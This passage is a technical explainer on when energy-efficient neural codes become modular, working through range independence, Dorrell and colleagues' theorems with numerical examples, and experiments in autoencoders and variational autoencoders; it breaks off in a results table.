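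Real neurons sometimes split a variable this way. In the retina, ON cells respond to increases in light and OFF cells to decreases. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues calculated that the split is worthwhile for variables that are active much of the time but not for sparse ones, which may be why it is less common in the cortex. The linear theorem therefore describes some populations better than others, and experiments have to show whether it applies to nonlinear networks.

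### Tests in trained networks

Whittington and colleagues trained networks on six independent variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the supervised experiments, a network received a random rotation of the variables and had to output random weighted sums of them. Shallow networks had one hidden layer of 188 units. Deep networks had five layers of 180 to 188 units. Their inputs were the cubes of the rotated values, so they had to learn a nonlinear transformation. Training penalised negative activity, squared activity and squared weights.

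Whittington and colleagues measured modularity by estimating how much information each active unit carried about each of six variables. For each unit, they calculated the share that concerned the variable it carried the most information about, then averaged these shares over units and rescaled the result. A score of 1 means every unit is informative about only one variable, and 0 means every unit is equally informative about all six. If every unit had three quarters of its information about one variable and a quarter about another, the score would be 0.7.

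When the required transformation was linear, the constrained networks became modular, as the theorem predicts. When it was nonlinear, units in the early layers mixed variables, and the mixing gradually decreased towards the output. Autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it, also mixed variables least at the compressed layer. Variational autoencoders trained on images with these constraints achieved competitive scores. These results suggest that the theory applies to networks the proof does not cover, but the experiments used only artificial data whose variables were independent by design.

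To test whether the ReLU helps merely by keeping most units silent, Whittington and colleagues instead penalised the sum of absolute activities at several strengths. The networks did not become modular, nor did they with a similar penalty on the weights.

Single-variable units can also form when the variables are far from independent. Whittington and colleagues trained autoencoders on six categories, exactly one of which was present at a time, so the presence of one ruled out the other five. Under both their own constraints and the penalty on absolute activity, units each represented one category. They proved the same result for nonnegative codes whose readout has no constant term. Categories are read out most efficiently when their activity patterns are at right angles, and nonnegative patterns can be at right angles only if they share no active neurons.

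### Grid cells and object-vector cells

The entorhinal cortex, which supports navigation, contains cells that seem to encode different variables. Grid cells encode the animal's location. Object-vector cells fire when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object, wherever the object is. Whittington and colleagues proposed that these cell types are separate because objects can appear anywhere, which makes location and object position independent.

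They tested the idea in simulated worlds of 16 by 16 locations, each with up to eight objects placed at random, at least eight steps apart. The model's units had an activity pattern for each location. Linear readouts had to predict from this pattern the location, whether an object was there, and which of four moves led towards the nearest object. Training also required a learned transformation for each move to turn the pattern at one location into the pattern at the next. This stands in for path integration, the ability to keep track of position from one's own movements. The same penalties on negative activity, energy and weights applied.

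With a ReLU, two kinds of unit emerged. Some fired on a grid that stayed the same when the objects moved. Others shifted their firing along with the objects and did not fire without them. To check that these were separate groups, Whittington and colleagues correlated each unit's activity maps between worlds with different object positions. The correlations formed a high cluster, whose units also scored high on a standard measure of how closely firing follows a triangular lattice, and a low cluster, whose units responded consistently around objects. Without the ReLU, there was a single cluster of units with many irregular peaks of activity.

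The model reproduces a known division between cell types from a general principle, with no instruction to form separate groups. Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain the tuning within each group, and they leave the grid's triangular shape to other work. They suggest that the same explanation covers cells that respond to the borders of an enclosure.

In a second version of the task, every world was identical, so the objects never moved. The grid-like units then warped towards the objects, much as grid cells do near rewards in some recordings. Whittington and colleagues attribute the change to a loss of independence, but fixing the objects also removes most combinations of location and object position from the data. The comparison therefore can't establish whether the mixing came from the change in probabilities or the change in support (the set of combinations that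 occur).

### Where the argument uses independence

Few natural variables are independent. An animal following a wall, for example, mostly faces along it. Methods that assume independence have trouble with such data. *Bayesian separation of spectral sources under non-negativity and full additivity constraints* (2009) notes that ICA algorithms were not designed for correlated sources. Modular neurons do not seem to require independence, or they should be rare. The category units were modular, and Dorrell and colleagues found that networks can stay modular when they train on clearly dependent variables.

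The energy argument uses independence in two places, but much weaker conditions are enough. The variance of a mixed neuron equals the sum of the variances of its two parts if the variables are uncorrelated. The offset equals b₁ + b₂ if both variables sometimes take their minimum together (or, where a weight is negative, if one takes its maximum while the other takes its minimum). A single such occurrence is enough to force the larger offset.

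Even the first requirement can sometimes be dropped. When animal and ground are correlated but every combination still occurs in the photographs, the modular code and the rotated code with its offset each use exactly as much energy as they do when all four photographs are equally common. The rotated code still needs its full offset because some photographs show a cow on sand. The covariance between animal and ground raises the variance of one mixed neuron and lowers that of the other by the same amount.

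Mixing can have the advantage if the variables never reach their minima together. Take the neuron 3s₁ + 4s₂ + b from the table, and suppose the variables are still uncorrelated with a mean of zero but are never both very low. If 3s₁ + 4s₂ never falls below −4, an offset of 4 is enough to keep the neuron's activity from going negative. The square of that offset is 16, which is less than the total of 9 + 16 = 25 for two separate neurons.

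## Range independence as the exact condition

Dorrell and colleagues turned the comparison of offsets into an exact test of whether the most energy-efficient linear code for any given finite dataset is modular. The test does not require the source variables to be independent or even uncorrelated.

### The optimisation problem

The model is a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes the source variables in its neurons and then recovers them with a linear readout:

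z = Ws + b,  s = Vz + c,  z ≥ 0

Here s lists the source variables and z the firing rates. W and V hold weights, while b and c hold constants. The network has at least one more neuron than there are variables. Among all codes that meet these conditions for every data point, the best one minimises

average of |z|² + λ(|W|² + |V|²)

The first term is the activity energy. |W|² and |V|² are the sums of the squared weights, and λ sets how strongly weights are penalized relative to activity.

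A data point's probability affects only the average, where common points count more than rare ones. It doesn't affect the constraints, because every data point must produce nonnegative rates and allow perfect recovery, even one that occurs once in a million.

The weight penalty never favours mixing in this problem. Column j of W holds the change in each neuron's activity when variable j increases by one. If the lengths of the columns are fixed, so is |W|², and |V|² is smallest when the columns are at right angles. A modular code always meets this condition because its variables share no neurons. Some mixed codes also meet it, including the rotated code for the photographs, so the choice between them and the modular code depends on activity energy.

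### Theorem 2.1 term by term

Consider a neuron that mixes the variables with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Write s̄ⱼ for variable j minus its mean, and w·s̄ for the weighted sum w₁s̄₁ + w₂s̄₂ + …. The neuron's activity is this sum plus the smallest offset that prevents a negative rate. The alternative is to give each variable its own neuron with the same weight. Theorem 2.1 states that the optimal representation is modular if and only if, for every w,

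(min w·s̄)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)²

Each minimum is the lowest value in the dataset, and the angle brackets denote an average over the dataset.

The first term is the squared offset of the mixed neuron. The second term, where ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ is the covariance of variables j and k, is the variance that the mixed neuron gains or loses because its variables are correlated. It counts each pair twice. The right side is the sum of the squared offsets of the separate neurons. The variances of the individual variables contribute equally to both codes, so they cancel.

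The formula relies on a sign convention. A separate neuron can encode either sⱼ or −sⱼ, and the more efficient choice is the one with the smaller offset. Before applying the test, one therefore reverses the sign of any variable whose minimum is further from its mean than its maximum is.

The strict inequality cannot hold literally "for every w". If only one weight is nonzero and it is positive, the neuron is already modular and both sides equal (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)², so the inequality fails. The test is informative only when w has two or more nonzero entries.

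If the inequality holds for all of these, splitting any mixed neuron into separate ones lowers the activity energy without raising the weight energy, so the best code must be modular. If the inequality fails for some w, with the left side smaller than the right, a modular code can be improved by adding a neuron with tiny weights εw and slightly weakening the modular neurons so that each variable's column keeps its length. The activity energy then falls in proportion to ε². The weight energy rises because the columns are no longer quite at right angles, but only in proportion to ε⁴, so the total energy falls when ε is small enough.

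This argument also explains why λ does not appear in the theorem. However heavily the weights are penalized, a small enough amount of mixing reduces the activity energy by more than it increases the weight penalty.

### Removing points from a grid

As an example of the test, let s₁ and s₂ each take the values −1, 0 and 1, with all nine combinations equally common. Both means are zero, both minimums are −1 and the covariance is zero. For w = (1, 1), the lowest value of s₁ + s₂ is −2, so the left side is 4 and the right side is 1 + 1 = 2. For any other w with two nonzero entries, the left side is (|w₁| + |w₂|)², which exceeds the right side, w₁² + w₂². The optimal code is therefore modular.

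Removing the centre point (0, 0) makes the two variables dependent, because s₂ can no longer be zero when s₁ is zero. But it changes none of these numbers, so the comparison is still 4 against 2.

Removing the corner (−1, −1) instead leaves eight points and raises both means to 1/8. After centring, each variable takes the values −9/8, −1/8 and 7/8. The minimum is further from the mean than the maximum, so the sign convention requires reversing the sign of both variables. Their centred values become −7/8, 1/8 and 9/8, and the missing corner is now the one where both are at their maximum.

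The average of s₁s₂ over the eight points is −1/8, and subtracting the product of the means, 1/64, gives a covariance of −9/64. A mixed neuron can benefit from the gap if it has negative weights on the reversed variables, so take w = (−1, −1). The largest remaining sum of the two variables is 9/8 + 1/8 = 10/8. The left side is therefore

(10/8)² + 2 × (−9/64) = 82/64 ≈ 1.28

and the right side is

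(7/8)² + (7/8)² = 98/64 ≈ 1.53

The inequality fails, so the best code contains mixed neurons.

The table adds two variations. In the first, half of the data lie at (1, 1), opposite the gap, and the rest are spread evenly over the other seven points. The second uses a finer grid with the values −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1.

| Data | Centred minimum and maximum | Covariance | Left side | Right side | Best code |
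|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 3 × 3 grid | −1, 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Modular |
| Centre removed | −1, 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Modular |
| Corner removed | −0.88, 1.13 | −0.14 | 1.28 | 1.53 | Mixed |
| Corner removed, half the data at (1, 1) | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.11 | 4.21 | 0.5 | Modular |
| 5 × 5 grid, corner removed | −0.96, 1.04 | −0.04 | 2.42 | 1.84 | Modular |

The last two rows also pass the test for every other w. On the finer grid, the missing corner leaves a smaller gap, so a mixed neuron can't reduce its offset enough. The row above it has the same support as the mixed case, but a neuron that uses the gap would fire at its maximum for half of the data. Once a corner is missing, whether neurons mix depends on the probabilities as well as the support.

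### The ellipse test

Dorrell and colleagues also give the condition a geometric form. They collect the minimums and covariances in a matrix F, which for two variables is

F =
| | |
|---|---|
| (min s̄₁)² | −⟨s̄₁s̄₂⟩ |
| −⟨s̄₁s̄₂⟩ | (min s̄₂)² |

With more variables, the squared minimums fill the diagonal and the negative covariances fill the other entries. Moving the covariance term to the right turns the inequality into

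(min w·s̄)² > wᵀFw

F also defines an ellipse, the set of points y for which yᵀF⁻¹y = 1. If w has length 1, the ellipse extends √(wᵀFw) from the centre in the direction of w. By Theorem 2.2, the best code is modular exactly when the convex hull of the centred data encloses this ellipse.

For the full grid, F is the identity matrix. The ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits exactly inside the square that the data span. Removing the corner changes F to

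F =
| | |
|---|---|
| 49/64 | 9/64 |
| 9/64 | 49/64 |

Towards the missing corner, the ellipse extends 0.95 from the centre but the hull only 0.88, so part of the ellipse lies outside.

The ellipse always touches the line where a variable is at its minimum, because the diagonal of F holds the squared minimums. This is the equality that occurs when w has a single nonzero entry. If the ellipse and the hull also touch elsewhere, the modular code is tied with a mixed one. For example, if the data evenly fill a disc of radius 1, the ellipse is the edge of the disc, and every rotation of the modular code performs equally well. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues exclude such ties by requiring the two boundaries to touch only at extreme points along the axes.

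The ellipse test can also go wrong when F has both positive and negative eigenvalues, in which case the equation describes an unbounded curve instead of an ellipse. The paper states that the optimal code must then mix, but this contradicts its own Theorem 2.1. Suppose thunder occurs on 10 days out of 100, a power cut also occurs on 10, and both occur on 6. Each squared minimum is 0.01 and the covariance is 0.05, so F has the eigenvalues 0.06 and −0.04. Yet no mixed neuron saves energy. If both weights are positive, neither code needs an offset, and the mixed neuron uses an extra 0.12w₁w₂ of energy because the two events sometimes coincide. If either weight is negative, the mixed neuron needs an offset that separate neurons avoid. The inequality of Theorem 2.1 therefore holds for every mixture, and the best code is modular. The geometric test is reliable only when F defines an ellipse. The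 same caution applies to the 2026 version, because it uses the same set in this case.

### The corner condition

Checking every w is unnecessary when the variables are range independent, because the best code is then always modular, whatever the correlations.

In the proof, a mixed neuron's activity is a sum of parts, one for each variable. Each part is offset just enough that its lowest value is zero. If every corner occurs, as range independence requires, all the parts are zero at some data point, so the neuron needs the full sum of the offsets. Its average squared activity is then the sum of the parts' average squares, plus twice the average product of each pair. These products are never negative, and they are positive at the corner where all the parts are highest, so the mixed neuron's average squared activity is always greater than the total for separate neurons.

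The two correlated collections of photographs, only one of which lacks cows on sand, show how the condition works. Let "cow" be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and let "sand" be 1 for sand and 0 for grass. In the collection with the gap, a neuron with activity

1 − cow − sand

never goes negative. It fires only for a camel on grass, in 100 of the 900 photographs, so its average squared activity is 0.11. Separate neurons for cow and sand with weights of the same size cost 0.89, so the best code includes some mixing.

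If cows on sand occur, the neuron must use an offset of 2 instead of 1. It then fires at 1 for a cow on grass or a camel on sand and at 2 for a camel on grass. In the correlated collection where every combination occurs, its average squared activity is 1.1, compared with 1.0 for separate, modular neurons, so the modular code has a small advantage. When all four combinations are equally common, the averages are 1.5 and 1.0. Correlation can therefore shrink the advantage of modular neurons, but it cannot reverse it as long as every combination occurs.

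### Why pairs are not enough

With three or more variables, every corner, meaning every joint combination of the variables' extremes, must occur. It is not enough for each pair to take every combination of its extremes. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent and each equals −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let s₃ = s₁ × s₂. Each pair of variables is statistically independent and takes all four combinations of values, but only four of the eight corners occur because any two variables determine the third.

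Two codes are possible for these data. One has three modular neurons with activity sⱼ + 1. The other has four neurons that each fire for a single condition, such as

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + 1)/2

| s₁, s₂, s₃ | Three modular neurons | Squared activity | Four condition-specific neurons | Squared activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 1, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 4 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 4 |
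| −1, 1, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | 4 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 4 |
| −1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 2 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 4 |
| Average | | 6 | | 4 |

The squared encoding weights add up to 3 in both codes, and so do the squared readout weights. The four mixed neurons therefore use a third less activity energy without increasing either sum. Scaling both codes up or down doesn't change this ratio, so no modular code can be optimal. Theorem 2.1 leads to the same conclusion. For w = (1, 1, 1), the lowest sum is −1 and the covariances are zero, so the comparison is 1 against 3 and the inequality fails.

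The paper is inconsistent on this point. The wording of Corollary 2.3 correctly requires the joint distribution to include "all extremal corners", but the accompanying formula constrains the variables only in pairs, both in the preprint and in the version Dorrell and colleagues published at ICLR 2025. The example above satisfies that formula, yet its best code is mixed. The proof needs all the joint corners because it moves a minimum inside a sum over all the variables.

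The formula also leaves out the corner where both variables of a pair are at their maximum. Reversing both signs moves the gap in the 3 × 3 grid without (−1, −1) to that corner, so the grid passes the formula even though mixing takes less energy. Theorem 2.1 classifies both examples correctly, so the error is only in the pairwise shortcut. The error matters in practice because checking pairs is much easier than applying the theorem. The three-variable example would also pass Roth and colleagues' pairwise test for factorised support.

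Joint corners are sufficient for a modular optimum but not necessary, as the 5 × 5 grid without its corner shows.

### Rare data points and approximate solutions

A corner counts in the theorem however rarely it occurs. Suppose a cow on sand appears in 1% of photographs and the other three combinations in 33% each. The neuron that singles out a camel on grass needs an offset of 2, and its average squared activity is 1.98, compared with a total of 0.68 for separate cow and sand neurons. If cows on sand never appeared and the other three combinations were equally common, the mixed neuron's average would be only 0.33 and the separate neurons' total would be 0.67, so the mixed neuron would have the lower activity.

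This sensitivity comes from requiring perfect reconstruction. A brain or a trained network might reconstruct the rare photograph imperfectly if this saved energy on the others. Dorrell and colleagues tested this with four points at the corners of a square, using the same probabilities. When they penalised reconstruction errors heavily, the network reproduced all four points and its neurons were modular. When they lowered the penalty, the network made some errors and its neurons became mixed. In practice, the effect of a rare combination therefore depends on how heavily errors on it are penalised.

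In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues derive an exact condition for a version of the problem that allows errors. In this version, the ellipse depends on how strongly the network penalises weights and activity relative to errors. In one simulated dataset, the best code was modular under weak penalties and mixed under strong ones. But this version still requires nonnegative rates for every data point, so even the rarest point counts fully towards the convex hull. It does not give a general rule for when a network can ignore a rare point.

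The original theorem also doesn't give the amount of mixing, only that the best code contains some if the inequality fails for even one w. To study the amount, Dorrell and colleagues generated many datasets and computed the best linear code for each. They measured mixing as the angle between the most mixed neuron's weights and the nearest variable's axis. The inequalities correctly predicted which datasets gave an angle of zero, and larger violations generally came with more mixing. A measure of the statistical dependence between the variables did not predict modularity. They also built two datasets that differed by one point, and removing that point changed the best code from modular to mixed.

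These simulations support the mathematics, but the theorem only identifies the code that uses the least energy. It does not show that a network will learn that code. A network may stop training before it reaches the optimum, or follow a learning rule that minimises a different objective. The convexity result does not guarantee that training will find the optimum, because it concerns the representational similarity matrix, whereas training changes weights. Small energy differences, such as 1.1 against 1.0 in the correlated photographs, may have little influence on a network that is only approximately efficient.

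### Other activity costs and circular variables

The exact inequality applies to squared firing rates, but the corner condition also holds for other measures of activity. Dorrell and colleagues considered costs that raise each firing rate to a power p, and found that modular codes remain optimal for range-independent variables whenever p is greater than 1.

The reason is that two parts of a mixed neuron can be active at once. If each part contributes a rate of 1, the mixed neuron fires at 2 and its penalty is 2ᵖ, while two separate neurons have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. For p = 2, the penalties are 4 and 2. For p = 1, which penalizes total firing, both are 2, so mixed codes with perpendicular columns can tie with the modular one even when every corner occurs.

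The result extends to variables that need more than one number. For example, a compass heading is a point on a circle, and a linear code represents it by its sine and cosine. Suppose a network must represent both a heading and the animal's position on a circular track, and every combination of the two occurs. If a neuron mixes them, one part of its activity depends on the heading and another on the position. The two parts sometimes reach their lowest values together, so the earlier argument applies and separate neurons are more efficient. A neuron may still combine the sine and cosine of the heading, because both belong to the same variable.

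For circular variables and for other values of p, Dorrell and colleagues proved only that range independence is sufficient. An exact condition would require the objective's value for the best modular code. That value is easy to calculate when the variable is a single number, but finding the best set of neurons for a circular variable may be as hard as solving the whole problem.

### Inputs that overlap

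So far, the network has received each variable separately. Real inputs usually mix variables, as when the animal and the ground both affect the same pixels. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, the network receives mixed inputs x = As and must reconstruct x. Column j of the matrix A describes how variable j changes the inputs.

If the columns of A are at right angles, the ellipse is the same as before. If two columns overlap, the weight penalty can favour mixing even when the range of the variables does not. If the overlap has the opposite sign from the mixing that would save activity energy, the pressures from weights and activity can cancel and leave a modular code.

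Dorrell and colleagues account for both effects with a new matrix:

F = λD(AᵀA)D − λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ − Σ

Σ holds the variances and covariances of the source variables. AᵀA holds the dot products between the columns of A. D is a diagonal matrix with entries

Dⱼⱼ² = (σⱼ² + (min s̄ⱼ)² + λ[(AᵀA)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ) / (λ[AᵀA]ⱼⱼ)

where σⱼ² is the variance of variable j. These entries reflect how strongly the best modular code represents each variable, and they keep the squared minimums on the diagonal of F. The paper calls the data tightly scattered if their convex hull encloses the resulting ellipse and the two boundaries touch only along the axes. Apart from the problem with unbounded curves, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a modular optimum.

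The formula is easier to follow for two variables with the same variance σ² and the same minimum −m. Let both columns of A have length 1 and a dot product of ρ. The off-diagonal entry of F is then

F₁₂ = ρ(σ² + m²) + 2λρ/(1 − ρ²) − ⟨s̄₁s̄₂⟩

On the full 3 × 3 grid, σ² is 2/3, m is 1 and the covariance is zero. With λ = 1 and an overlap of ρ = 0.2, F₁₂ is 0.75. In the test along the diagonal, 4 exceeds 2 + 2 × 0.75 = 3.5, so the best code is modular. Raising the overlap to 0.3 increases the 3.5 to 4.32, which exceeds 4, so the best code is mixed even though the variables are statistically independent and every corner occurs.

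The best code for the grid without (−1, −1) can change in the other direction, from mixed to modular. With perpendicular inputs, the two numbers in the geometric form of the test are 1.56 and 1.81, and the best code is mixed. With λ = 1 and an overlap of −0.1, the second number falls to 1.13 and the best code becomes modular. Dorrell and colleagues confirmed both kinds of reversal numerically in example datasets.

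Range independence therefore guarantees a modular code only when the variables affect the inputs in perpendicular directions. Random directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many inputs, with a typical overlap of about 0.1 for 100 inputs, but natural variables need not affect the senses in random directions. When these directions overlap, the best code also depends on λ. In the full grid with ρ = 0.3, for example, a λ close to zero would make the best code modular again.

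### Earlier conditions in matrix factorisation

Research on matrix factorisation had already linked the recovery of hidden variables to how widely the data spread. Matrix factorisation writes a table of measurements Y as a product AS, where A mixes the hidden variables S, as in ICA. Researchers look for conditions under which only one pair of A and S fits, apart from changes in order and scale.

David Donoho and Victoria Stodden (2003) studied the case in which both A and S are nonnegative. As Dorrell and colleagues describe their result, the factorisation is unique if the data surround a round cone inside the region where every variable is positive. For N variables, this cone contains the points x for which

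x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N ≥ √(N − 1) |x|

Each boundary of the region is where one variable is zero, and the cone touches it along the line where all the other variables are equal. To surround the cone, the data must include, for each variable, points where that variable is zero while the others vary.

With two variables, the cone fills the positive quadrant. The data surround it if each variable is sometimes zero while the other is positive, which is close to the property of independent sources that Plumbley used in his argument. The collection of photographs without cows on sand meets this condition, because a cow on grass has (cow, sand) coordinates (1, 0) and a camel on sand has (0, 1). The most efficient neural code for this collection still mixes the variables. Its mixed neuron, 1 − cow − sand, requires a constant, which the autoencoder allows but the product AS does not. Conditions for recovering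 variables in one model therefore do not automatically apply to another.

Gokcan Tatli and Alper Erdogan (2021) developed a related scattering condition for polytopic matrix factorisation, which uses shapes with flat sides, such as a cube. Their condition and Donoho and Stodden's both compare the data with a shape that does not depend on A, whereas the ellipse in *Convex Efficient Coding* changes with A and with the data's covariance.

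The earlier conditions are also only sufficient, so data that fail them may still have a unique factorisation. Dorrell and colleagues believe theirs is the first necessary and sufficient condition for a form of semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, in which only one of the two factors must be nonnegative. They obtained it by fixing a particular penalty on activity and weights, which makes the problem convex.

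## Tests in feedforward networks and image models

The exact condition covers linear codes that reconstruct their variables perfectly, whereas trained networks are usually nonlinear and make small errors. Dorrell and colleagues therefore tested three looser predictions of the theory in nonlinear networks. Cutting a larger corner off the data should cause more mixing. Cutting a corner should also cause more mixing than removing a similar amount of data from the middle, and more than correlating the variables while keeping every corner. The rival hypothesis is that mixing depends only on how strongly the variables depend on each other.

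### Scoring modularity when variables are correlated

Testing this requires a score that correlation between the variables doesn't distort. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) proposed a score called InfoM in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*. Like the score Whittington and colleagues used, it averages the share of each unit's information that concerns its main variable, then rescales the average so that 1 means fully modular.

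InfoM fails when variables are correlated. In the correlated photographs where every combination occurs, the ground neuron that looked like a camel detector carries 1 bit about the ground and 0.53 bits about the animal. The ground's share of the total is 1/1.53, or 65%, which rescales to a score of 0.31 even though the neuron is modular.

Dorrell and colleagues corrected this with conditional InfoM, or CInfoM. It measures what a unit reveals about one variable to someone who already knows all the others:

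I(zⱼ; sᵢ | s₋ᵢ) = I(zⱼ; s) − I(zⱼ; s₋ᵢ)

Here I is mutual information, zⱼ is the activity of unit j, s is the full set of variables and s₋ᵢ is the set without variable i. Dividing by H(sᵢ | s₋ᵢ), the uncertainty about variable i that remains once the others are known, gives a number Cᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. For n variables,

CInfoM = (average over units of [maxᵢ Cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ] − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Once the ground is known, the example neuron gives no further information about the animal, so its value for the animal is 0. Knowing the animal leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the ground, all of which the neuron removes, so its value for the ground is 1 and it now gets the full score of 1. However, CInfoM is undefined when the other variables determine one exactly, as in the earlier example with s₃ = s₁ × s₂, because no uncertainty remains to divide by.

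To measure dependence between the variables themselves, Dorrell and colleagues used normalised multi-information:

(Σᵢ H(sᵢ) − H(s)) / (Σᵢ H(sᵢ) − maxᵢ H(sᵢ))

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. The result is 0 for independent variables and 1 when one variable determines all the others. It is 0.53 for the correlated photographs in which every combination occurs and only slightly higher, 0.60, for those without cows on sand. If dependence alone caused mixing, datasets with the same multi-information would produce equally modular networks, no matter how the dependence arose.

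### What-where regression and source autoencoding

The simplest test used images of 9 by 9 pixels, divided into nine regions of 3 by 3, with a single pixel switched on. The network had to output two whole numbers from 1 to 9, one for the region containing the pixel ("where") and one for the pixel's position within that region ("what"). It had one hidden layer of 25 ReLU units. Training minimised the squared error plus a penalty, typically 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights and squared hidden activities.

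Each of the 81 combinations of what and where lit a different pixel, so the input weights could give every image its own pattern of hidden-unit activity. The network could therefore mix the two variables in any nonlinear way. When all 81 images were equally common, its units still formed two separate groups, one for what and one for where. The same happened when letter-like shapes of five pixels replaced the single pixel.

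As a control, Dorrell and colleagues trained networks without the nonnegativity and energy constraints. These networks also learned the task, but their units responded to both variables, so the task alone does not produce modular units. The control removed both constraints, so it doesn't separate their effects.

They then changed the training data in three ways:

- **Cutting a corner.** They removed images from one corner of the 9 by 9 table of combinations. With one image missing the units stayed modular, but with more missing, mixed units appeared.
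- **Removing central data.** They removed images along the table's diagonals, starting in the middle and working outwards. The units stayed modular even at the extreme, when one image was missing from each corner.
- **Adding correlation.** They duplicated images along a diagonal. This caused less mixing than a cut corner with the same mutual information between what and where.

The linear theorem also predicts that the best code is modular when a grid this fine is missing one corner, since the two sides of its inequality are 50.0 and 31.2. But it predicts the same when three points are cut (38.4 against 29.8), so for this network it is a better guide to the trend than to the exact threshold.

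The corners here depend on how the outputs are numbered. One corner contains low-numbered pixels in low-numbered regions, and a different numbering would put other images there.

In the second experiment, an autoencoder received three variables, each with 21 possible values between 0 and 1. Its encoder and decoder were two-layer networks with 16 hidden units, joined by a layer of six units. The training loss gave reconstruction error and negative activity a weight of 1 each, activity energy 0.01 and weight energy 0.0001. The six units were modular when the variables were independent. Removing data from the corners of the distribution, where the variables take extreme values together, reduced CInfoM, a measure of modularity, far more than removing central data or adding correlation did at similar levels of multi-information. Because the variables were already separate in the input, the experiment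 shows only whether the network keeps them apart, not whether it can separate mixed variables.

### Quantised units and rendered images

For a harder test, Dorrell and colleagues used Hsu and colleagues' quantised latent autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into one number per unit, and the model rounds each number to the nearest of that unit's ten possible values. The decoder reconstructs the image from these values. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training computes gradients as if rounding left the numbers unchanged.

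The limit on values rules out some mixtures, as it did for the photographs, and a strong penalty on the weights discourages others. The penalty also favours simple decoders, and because each value recurs across many images, the simplest decoder gives it the same meaning in all of them.

Hsu and colleagues compared models on four sets of images. The table gives the models' average InfoM scores across the four sets and their scores on one of them, Isaac3D, which contains computer-generated scenes with a robot and an object.

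| Model | Average InfoM | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Nonnegative, energy-limited autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| β-variational autoencoder | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Quantised latent autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Quantised, without weight penalty | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Quantisation and the weight penalty both contribute, but Hsu and colleagues say they don't understand why the method performs so well. They also worry that its discrete units may suit these benchmarks because the variables that generate the images are discrete too. *Tripod* (2024), which combines quantisation with two other constraints, raised the average only to 0.78.

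Dorrell and colleagues ran the range experiment on images that varied in six of Isaac3D's nine variables, 12,288 in all, using models with 12 quantised units. Removing the corners of the variables' joint range again caused more mixing than the other two changes. The theorem doesn't cover this network, which has neither nonnegative units nor a penalty on activity, so the offset argument can't explain the result. Dorrell and colleagues argue by analogy that quantisation, like those two constraints, gives the network preferred axes and limits how much of activity space it uses. The experiment is stronger evidence that corners matter than that the proposed mechanism is correct.

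### Why variational autoencoders align with variables

The β-variational autoencoder is an older method that also tends to give each variable its own unit. Its encoder produces a mean μⱼ and a noise level σⱼ for each unit, and the decoder receives a random sample from that range. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus β times a penalty for each unit:

½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The penalty in a variational autoencoder pulls every unit towards a standard bell curve. The combined distribution of several independent units of this kind is the same in every direction, so the penalty's target does not favour any set of axes. Unlabelled data cannot determine the axes either. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the units' alignment with particular directions in the data to the way the encoder adds noise to each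 unit separately.

Suppose moving the code by one step in one direction changes the image by 2, and a step in a perpendicular direction changes it by 1. The penalty stops the encoder from removing the noise and in effect fixes the product of the two noise variances, say at 0.0001. If each direction has its own unit, the encoder can put less noise on the direction that changes the image more, and the smallest possible average squared error is 0.04. After a 45-degree rotation, a step in either unit changes the image by 1.58 and the smallest possible error rises to 0.05, so training favours the unrotated code.

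If both directions changed the image equally, the errors would be the same and the axes would remain arbitrary. In general, the noise favours the axes of principal component analysis, which are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports the same preference in a simpler linear model. These axes match the source variables only under certain conditions. For example, when two equally influential variables are positively correlated, the data vary most along their sum and least along their difference, so the noise favours units that mix the two variables.

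### Training on correlated images

The target distribution creates another difficulty because it treats the units as independent. Only 5% of the correlated photographs show a cow on sand, but a model with one independent unit for the animal and one for the ground would generate that combination 25% of the time. This mismatch adds a penalty of 0.53 bits per photograph. Barlow's recoding avoids the penalty because its units are independent, but its second unit, which signals an unusual ground, is mixed. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that when continuous variables are dependent but the target distribution treats the units as independent, only mixed units can match the data perfectly.

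They measured the effect in 4,260 models. In the training sets, they weighted each combination of two variables by exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the difference between the variables as a fraction of their range. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The table shows results for object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, averaged over 180 variational autoencoders of six types at each correlation strength. A higher entanglement score means that the two variables are harder to separate. The second column, calculated from the formula, gives the weight of a combination with one variable at its minimum and the other at its maximum, relative to combinations where d = 0.

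| σ | Relative weight of the corner | Entanglement of correlated pair | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000004 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No correlation | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

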